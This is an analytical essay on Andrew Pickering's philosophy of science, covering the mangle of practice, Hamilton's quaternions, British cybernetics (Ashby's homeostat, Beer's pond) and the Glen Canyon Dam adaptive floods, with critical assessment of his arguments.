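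The solution came to Hamilton on 16 October 1843 as he walked along a canal in Dublin, and he carved i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1 on a bridge. Oregon State University's *Quaternions* calls this perhaps the most famous mathematical graffiti of all time. The next day, in *Letter from Sir William R. Hamilton to John T. Graves, Esq*, he reminded his friend that he had long wanted a theory of triplets. He now had a theory of quadruplets in which the order of multiplication mattered. This is a good example of accommodation, since he changed both the rules and the goal.

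Pickering also used Hamilton's case to argue against the Strong Programme. David Bloor had argued that social circumstances determined Hamilton's metaphysics, his view of what algebra is about. Pickering replied that the metaphysics, like everything else, changed in the course of the work.

The philosopher David Corfield, in *The history of quaternions* (2006), objected to Pickering's choice of quaternions as an example. He said that historians who want to show that things could have gone differently tend to study a subject's earliest days, when only a few eccentric people are involved. In Pickering's account, quaternions linked algebra to geometry only locally, and in the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside broke them up to make modern vector analysis. Corfield pointed to a bibliography of about 1,300 works on quaternions and related algebras in physics, which a reader might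 not expect from this account. He doubted that one man's quest reveals much about the work of so many people.

### Do things act?

Many sociologists objected more to the word "agency" than to the history. The best-known dispute is in *Science as Practice and Culture* (1992), a collection that Pickering edited. Its first part sets out positions, and its second contains arguments with neighbouring schools. Pickering was delighted when Harry Collins of Bath sent in an attack, written with Steven Yearley, on Latour and his colleague Michel Callon, and Latour and Callon replied. Pickering said in Aarhus that, until then, people in the field had been friends who agreed not to criticise one another in public.

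In Pickering's summary, Collins and Yearley posed a dilemma for sociologists of science. A sociologist can treat statements about what things do as scientists' statements and explain them socially, but then only people act in the account. Or the sociologist can try to describe what the things really do, but scientists have the instruments and training for that, so the sociologist ends up repeating what scientists say.

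Callon and Latour answered with semiotics, the study of signs. In a text, a microbe can be a character just as a person can, and it may turn from a real thing into a human invention and back. Pickering found this ingenious but wasn't sure he had fully understood it. He also thought it was a retreat, because he had brought machines into his account to get away from texts.

Pickering's own reply is that nobody knows what the apparatus will do while research is going on, so the scientist is in no better position than the sociologist. A historian can therefore follow Glaser from one failure to the next without settling how bubbles form. This avoids the dilemma as long as the historian says only that the chamber produced no tracks. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the historian wants to explain why.

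A second objection is that things have no intentions. Pickering accepted this and broke, "with a thrill of transgression", with Callon and Latour, who wanted to describe people and things in the same terms. Glaser had plans, and we cannot understand what he did without them, but Pickering saw no reason to think that televisions or DNA have any. The historians Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin told him that he should therefore not speak of agency at all. He answered that people have long used the word without implying a purpose, and cited William Whewell, who in 1841 listed men, horses, water, wind and steam as agencies that might do the same work.

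Pickering made the separation between agency and purpose explicit in the 2023 essay. Agency in the minimal sense is just doing something. The quark apparatus had this kind of agency, while "all of the purpose was on the human side". Purpose requires a special arrangement of parts, such as the feedback loop in a thermostat.

This clears up the confusion but makes the claim much less surprising. Collins and Yearley presumably accepted that magnets hold things up. They doubted that sociologists had anything to add about how, and a thinner definition of agency doesn't address that doubt.

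The argument went on for years. In 1999 the journal *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* ran a discussion of *The Mangle of Practice* in the same issue as a dispute between Bloor and Latour, and Kristian Hvidtfelt Nielsen told Pickering in Aarhus that the debates seemed to be getting less constructive and more personal. Pickering replied that Bloor and Latour worked in incommensurable paradigms, Thomas Kuhn's term for frameworks with no common standard by which to judge them. He added that Latour's side could understand Bloor's, but not the reverse. This may accurately describe Pickering's own journey from Edinburgh, but it is rather too convenient as a reply to critics, since it turns any objection from Bloor into further evidence that Bloor has not understood.

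### Explanation or redescription?

The book has been very successful, though its success doesn't show that it explains anything. Pickering (2025), in *Pickering's Cybernetics*, put its citations at nearly 7,000, and scholars have taken up its vocabulary in fields as far from physics as translation studies.

Pickering wrote that the resistances Glaser met "just happened". He was partly right, because Glaser did not know that his trigger would fail, so the reason for the failure cannot explain why he built it. But a failure can be unexpected and still have a cause. If the chamber expands too slowly to catch the tracks, the trigger will fail for anybody. Pickering would not let historians project such explanations back in time, and he noted that Glaser's theory of bubbles had turned out to be wrong. That error is a reason to be careful about any particular explanation, but it does not show that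 the failure had no explanation.

Quaternions make the point more sharply, because here we know why Hamilton's triplets failed. He wanted the length of a product to equal the product of the lengths. The triples (1, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 1) have squared lengths of 3 and 21, so their product should have a squared length of 63. No three whole-number squares add up to 63, though four do (49 + 9 + 4 + 1), so no rule that turns whole-number triples into whole-number triples can work. In the 1870s Georg Frobenius proved a more general result. Number systems that extend the real numbers, allow division and give the same product however the factors are grouped exist only in one, two and four dimensions. Hamilton could have stopped trying, or cared about something other than length, but no rearrangement of his triplets would have met his requirements, so the resistance he met did not just happen.

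The mangle does explain how scientists' plans change as they work. It accounts for why Glaser, who wanted to work alone, ended up running a team, and why Hamilton, who wanted three dimensions, settled for four. A historian who assumed that their interests or goals were fixed would get both cases wrong, so the case studies support the mangle as useful advice about how to write history.

The mangle rules out very little as a theory. If a project fails, the scientists have met a resistance; if they change course, they have accommodated it; and if everything goes to plan, they are on an island of stability. The interest model was at least specific enough to fail when Pickering tried it on particle physics, but it is hard to describe a laboratory that the mangle would not fit.

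## The Cybernetic Brain (2010) and Acting with the World (2025)

Pickering turned to cybernetics in the late 1990s. In his 2025 talk to the Cybernetics Society, he said he had "somehow got the idea" that it was a radically different sort of science from physics. He soon tired of reading about thermostats and steam-engine governors. He did not enjoy the work of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field, and he found the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch baffling. He preferred the British cyberneticians: Grey Walter, Ross Ashby, Stafford Beer, Gordon Pask and, later, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson.

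For some years Pickering gave an entertaining talk about three of the cyberneticians without knowing why they interested him. He ended an early version by asking the audience what they thought. Pickering and Nielsen record that he worked out the answer before a talk at Virginia Tech. Ashby's homeostat was "just like a little engineering model" of the world Pickering had described in *The Mangle of Practice*. "They were me, in a sense, and I was them," he said, and admitted that this was a pretty stupid reason for studying anybody. A better reason was that they had built machines that could act in an unpredictable world, while he had only written a book about doing so.

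### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby was a research psychiatrist who built the homeostat in his spare time in 1948. He wanted to imitate homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its temperature, for instance, nearly constant while its surroundings change. The machine consisted of several units wired together. On top of each unit a needle dipped into a trough of water, and the unit had to keep the current through the needle within set limits. It worked like this:

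1. Each unit sends currents to the others and receives currents from them, so the other units serve as its environment.
2. A disturbance in one unit changes the currents in the rest, which then act back on it.
3. While the current stays within the limits, the unit leaves its own wiring alone.
4. If the current goes outside them, a relay operates a switch, which changes the resistance of the unit's circuit to a value from a table of random numbers.
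5. If that doesn't help, the relay operates again, and the unit goes on trying settings until the currents settle down.

To see why a new setting can help, suppose a disturbance passes round the other units and comes back multiplied by k. If k is 0.5, the disturbance shrinks to a half, then a quarter, and dies out. If k is 2, it doubles each time round until it sets off the relay. A new resistance changes k, so the unit can find a value that works by chance, without containing any information about the other units. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Walter was less impressed by a machine that did so much to stay the same, and called it *Machina sopora*, roughly "sleepy machine".

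The homeostat resembles the mangle in that a current outside the limits corresponds to a resistance in Pickering's sense, and the rewiring to an accommodation. It is a good model of being surprised and trying again, but a poor one of learning from the surprise, because its new wiring comes from a table of random numbers. Donald Glaser, by contrast, worked out why one bubble chamber had failed before he chose the next. The artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained of a machine that "so relentlessly ignores its experience", a remark that Andrew (2011) repeats in *The Cybernetic Brain*, a review for the journal *Kybernetes*.

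Random search also becomes hopeless as a machine grows. If each part has an even chance of being in a workable state on any trial, and all the parts must be right at once, a machine with n parts needs about 2ⁿ trials. With 60 parts and one trial a second, that takes about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If each part could keep a good setting, the machine would need about seven trials. Pickering knew of the difficulty and mentioned a similar result of Ashby's to The Santiago Boys. Ashby designed another machine, DAMS, to overcome the homeostat's limits, but Andrew notes that Ashby eventually realised it had not.

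### The brain as an organ for adapting

*The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) makes two main claims. The first is that British cyberneticians thought of the brain as an organ for doing things, and above all for adapting to unfamiliar situations, whereas most people think of it as an organ for reasoning about the world. The second is that this view went with a view of the world as something nobody can fully know. Beer called things like brains, firms and economies "exceedingly complex systems". They can still surprise us however much data we collect about them, so we have to learn to cope.

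Walter's "tortoises" are probably the most persuasive example. They were small robots, also from 1948, that steered round obstacles and homed in on lights. When Walter added a simple learning circuit, their behaviour surprised and baffled him, although he had designed every part. Carrigan (2019), in *Driving robots mad*, reproduces Walter's account of one such case. If a tortoise learned to associate the same sound with both an attractive light and backing away from an obstacle, it could start backing away from the light too, and so be unable to reach its "source of nourishment". Walter compared this to neurotic behaviour in people exposed to conflicting influences.

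Bateson had a similar idea about human beings. He traced schizophrenia to the "double bind", in which somebody faces contradictory demands that they cannot escape. The Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing tried to replace ordinary treatment by having therapists and patients live together for long periods, which might change them both. By Andrew's account, nurses in one London house looked after difficult patients around the clock, but the patients were free to go out and sometimes went to the shops undressed. The house closed after the neighbours complained. Pask brought adaptation into the arts. His Musicolour machine responded to music with coloured light, and he worked on the Fun Palace, an unbuilt London arts centre whose movable parts would have rearranged themselves in response to visitors and sometimes prompted them to do something new.

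None of the cyberneticians used the word "ontology", and Pickering conceded in 2025 that his account of their shared view of the world does not appear explicitly in any of their writings. He called his search for their common essence "a mad project" and said that, in retrospect, "I made up my own story of what they had in common". The story covered only some of their work, but he still thought it a good one, more fundamental than the writings he had drawn it from.

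Historians always select, so Pickering's selectivity is less damaging than it sounds. But if he chose the projects because they fitted his idea of an unknowable world, their agreement with that idea cannot confirm it. His selection also smoothed over a serious division among people who shared a belief in the adaptive brain but evidently disagreed about how to treat patients. Walter and Ashby saw mental illness as something to conquer with electroconvulsive therapy, drugs and hypnosis, while Bateson and Laing rejected a sharp line between normal and abnormal.

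Reviewers mostly liked the book. Andrew, who had worked in cybernetics himself, found it "extremely interesting, well-written and important". He pointed out that statisticians also deal with uncertainty all the time, but allowed that they usually assume a fixed structure and are uncertain only about the numbers in it, whereas in a firm the structure itself may be unclear. *Cybernetics in Action*, another sympathetic review, found the book's ontology rather vague and noted that computer science was nearly absent. It added that cognitive scientists already made regular use of ideas about bodies and surroundings, which makes Pickering's alternative look less neglected than he thought.

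### A pond to run a factory

Beer took the idea a long way in his work in the steel industry. In the 1950s people expected computers to run factories automatically. Beer compared such a factory to a dog whose spinal cord has been cut below the brain. The factory would have reflexes but couldn't adapt, so it would carry on making its product even if customers stopped buying it. Beer thought it needed a brain, by which he meant something like Ashby's homeostat.

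By 1960 Stafford Beer had a partial simulation running at Templeborough Rolling Mills, owned by his employer, United Steel. Every day clerks turned figures such as tons bought, the cost of raw material and cash at the bank into 12 variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic environment. An artificial brain was supposed to keep the two sets in balance, but nobody had built one, so the managers did this themselves.

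Beer had a theoretical reason for thinking that the brain would have to be very complicated. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of different states a system can take up, which he called its variety. Suppose that the environment can produce D different disturbances and the controller has R possible responses. Suppose also that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome if the response is the same. Then each response can produce a desired outcome for at most one disturbance, so R responses can deal with at most R disturbances. In general,

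number of different outcomes ≥ D/R,

and the controller can hold everything to a single outcome only if R is at least as large as D. Each of Ashby's first units had 25 settings. Faced with 50 disturbances, it could at best narrow them down to two outcomes.

A factory faces far more than 50 disturbances, and computers were very expensive. Beer decided it would be easier to find a complicated system than to design one. He tried to get water fleas from a pond to swallow iron filings, so that he could influence them with magnets, and to work with single-celled organisms that respond to light. Eventually he set up a whole pond in a tank, with a leech among other things. In 1962 he reported that he tinkered with the pond from time to time "in the middle of the night".

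Beer's pond never ran anything. The water fleas excreted the iron, which fouled the water. In Aarhus, Pickering said that the research had failed for a practical reason, not one of principle. But by 2022, when he spoke to The Santiago Boys, he was describing a harder problem. Beer had to find a way to make the pond "care about" the state of the factory, which would have required a deep understanding of both.

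The second explanation is better, and it is awkward for Pickering. Ashby's law sets the minimum number of responses a controller needs, but it does not guarantee that a controller with enough responses will make the right ones. A pond has enormous variety, but it could settle into a stable condition, full of algae, while the steel mill went bankrupt. Somebody would have to connect the mill's difficulties to the pond's so that the pond recovered only when the mill did, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that while treating both as black boxes.

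Beer and Pask had more success with metal threads that grew between electrodes in a chemical cell. They rewarded a cell when it reacted in a way they wanted, and trained it to respond to different frequencies of sound by connecting it to a microphone. Rewards let them give the cell a purpose, which Beer never found a way to do with the pond. His later Viable System Model still included human managers. It was a plan for organisations with five levels, from production units to the board, in which information and proposals move in both directions. He tried it on the Chilean economy in the early 1970s, in Project Cybersyn, but Pickering told Davenport that "in practice, it hardly got started".

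### A science of control?

Wiener defined cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine. He had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the war, and many critics have since regarded the field as a science for soldiers, managers and the police. Pickering called the military objection a "doctrine of original sin". He argued that British cybernetics came out of psychiatry, and that a science is not tainted forever by its origins. He also argued that "control" in Britain meant a gentler give-and-take in which each side adjusts to the other, like Pask's idea of conversation.

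The historian of economics Philip Mirowski was not persuaded. Goodwin's *Is the Network a Brain?* reports his objections that the US Office of Naval Research had funded Pask for fifteen years, that Pickering ignored the computer, and that he refused to discuss the economist Friedrich Hayek. The navy's funding makes British cybernetics harder to present as separate from the American kind, though it does not make a light show a weapon. The psychiatric defence is odd in any case, because a patient receiving electric shocks in the 1950s might have seen psychiatry as a form of control.

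Hayek also thought that nobody could know enough to run an economy from the centre, and concluded that we should rely on markets. The writer Evgeny Morozov, whom Goodwin quotes as finding the book "awful", put this to Pickering in the Santiago Boys interview. Pickering replied that a market is "fixed and not experimental" and is based on a fixed picture of what people are like. This is a weak answer. Firms constantly launch products without knowing whether anybody will buy them, and close when nobody does, which looks a good deal like trying things out in an unknowable world, even if one dislikes the results.

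Pickering had faced a more general version of the problem in Aarhus in April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. He had contrasted a science of representation and domination with cybernetics, and suggested that people who took the cybernetic view seriously would make a better world. Someone in the audience objected that an ontology of constant change could serve warfare just as well. Pickering conceded the point at once. "There's nothing magically good about this ontology," he said. A former student had just sent him a link to a US Defense Department site about "netcentric warfare", an approach rather like Beer's that relied on keeping everyone informed about everything.

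He then tried to limit the damage by arguing that Beer had shown people could also use the ontology democratically, and that there might be no external standard of "better" anyway, only what emerges from experiment. His example was the sound of Jimi Hendrix's guitar, which nobody could have specified in 1960 and which turned out to be fantastic. But netcentric warfare emerged from experiment too, so we need some other standard to prefer Hendrix to it. When Morozov asked in 2022 whether cybernetics needed such a standard, Pickering said he was "not so sure".

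By 2025 Pickering was defending a more modest position. Cybernetics "can be police-science", he told the Cybernetics Society, but people can also use it to criticise and to build. This view is easier to accept, and it implies that the politics of cybernetics come from the people who use it.

### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Pickering commented on AI in the interview that Davenport published in February 2021. She asked about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had learned by trial and error and whose reasoning was hard to extract. He answered that "all knowledge is developed in a 'black box way'", since in his view we never know what will work until we try it. But he thought that neural networks were basically pattern recognisers and that pattern recognition was a poor model of human knowledge, because people don't walk around pointing at things and saying "cat" and "dog". He added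 that mainstream AI reinforces "a very thin model of people as disembodied knowers", on which modern society depends.

The cat-and-dog remark was a reasonable complaint about programs that label pictures. It fitted AlphaGo less well, since that program chose moves and improved by playing, which is fairly close to Pickering's own idea of learning through action. The remark is also dated, because neural networks now hold conversations and write software. Pickering's old opponent Collins (2024) wrote of "startling improvements in language handling" in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. The complaint about disembodied knowers concerns what people come to think human beings are like when they take such programs as the model, so it does not depend on how well the programs perform.

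He was more enthusiastic about robots. In *The Cybernetic Brain* he treated Rodney Brooks of MIT, whose robots react directly to their surroundings without building a detailed internal picture, as an heir to Walter. He joked in Aarhus that he kept being nice to Brooks in the hope of being invited to his laboratory. In a 2022 interview for *The Santiago Boys*, he was asked about Silicon Valley's feedback loops and saw them as only diluted cybernetics in the service of profit. His 2025 talk and essay do not discuss AI, and his 2021 remarks were about human knowledge and capitalism, not about whether AI systems are safe.

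### Acting on nature and acting with it

*Acting with the World* moves from machines to rivers, farms and fires. *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2025), an essay published a few months after the book, begins with Bateson, who described nature as a tangle of feedback loops. People can change one part of the tangle but can't calculate all the effects. The pesticide DDT, for example, kills songbirds as well as the insects it is meant to kill. Pickering goes further and argues that environmental disasters are "the necessary complement of our mastery of nature".

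Bateson's remedy was for people to think differently, but Pickering wanted them to act differently, and he used two terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain how. Enframing is imposing our will on the world and treating nature as a stock of resources. Poiesis, in Pickering's use, is finding out what nature tends to do and fitting our actions to it. His examples of poiesis include moving Dutch dykes back so that the land can absorb floods, the Japanese farmer Masanobu Fukuoka's method of growing crops without ploughing or weeding, and the small, frequent fires with which Aboriginal Australians prevented large ones. He also included Amazonian shamanism, which some readers who accept the dyke example will find less convincing.

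The early response was friendly. Shanks (2025), in *andrew pickering acting with the world*, praised the book's "elegant and compelling clarity" and its case studies. Of these, Shanks discusses the Colorado River at greatest length. Pickering thought engineers there had stumbled on a cybernetic way of working without calling it that.

### The Glen Canyon floods

Engineers completed the Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, in 1963. It held back the water and generated electricity as planned, but it also trapped most of the sediment. Downstream, sandbanks eroded, native plants and fish came under threat, and non-native species moved in.

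In 1983 the operators had to release a great deal of water in an emergency, and the flood happened to rebuild sandbanks and habitats for a while. This led to the Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program, under which the operators opened the gates to make artificial floods, measured what happened downstream and adjusted the next flood accordingly. The new sandbanks eroded. Two rivers, the Paria and the Little Colorado, join the Colorado below the dam and bring their own sediment, so the next idea was to release water when heavy rain had washed extra sediment into them. The operators wrote this timing into the dam's operating rules. The floods have to continue because the damage returns between them.

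Pickering described this as a dance of agency and said that the dam operators act "just like Ashby's homeostats", sending out a signal and reconfiguring themselves in response to what comes back. The comparison captures the repeated adjustment but leaves out most of the reasoning. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program*, a set of teaching slides, describes the programme's approach as management by experiment "versus trial & error", with formal experimental design and hypothesis testing. A homeostat would have tried floods at random, whereas the operators had a theory that the river was short of sand and knew where to find some.

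Pickering considered the monitoring straightforward and the models "revisable guides to seeing in the dark", and he quoted Kai Lee, a pioneer of adaptive management, who regarded surprise as normal. The slides also include a call for explicit attention to uncertainty, so he was right that nobody expected to calculate the river's behaviour once and for all. But his own example doesn't support his conclusion that science is "ancillary, at most, to poiesis". Without measurements, the operators could not have told whether a flood had worked, and without some understanding of sediment they would have had little reason to wait for the Paria.

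He also wrote that the programme "has been successful in restoring the Colorado ecosystem". His evidence is a 2019 statement by the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam and so has an interest in the result. As he quotes it, the bureau credits the new approach with "rebuilding" beaches, sandbars and other resources, and he adds the words "and maintaining" in square brackets. He gives no figures for the area of the sandbars or for the native fish whose decline was part of the original problem. Earlier in the same essay he says that the operators restored the ecosystem "to a degree at least". His evidence supports that description, or perhaps only the slightly weaker claim that the floods repair some of the sandbanks for a time. To show more, he would need many years of independent measurements of both sand and wildlife, compared with what would have happened without the floods.

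The dam is still there, and its operators can time a flood to match a storm on the Paria only because they control the Colorado. In this case, acting with the river depends on having first acted on it.

People decided that they preferred the sandbanks and the native fish; they did not discover this aim by watching the river. Pickering writes of finding out "what nature wants to do", but rivers also erode sandbanks, and alien fish that thrive below a dam are as much a part of nature as the native ones. The decision may well be a good one, but the experimental floods could only help people carry it out.
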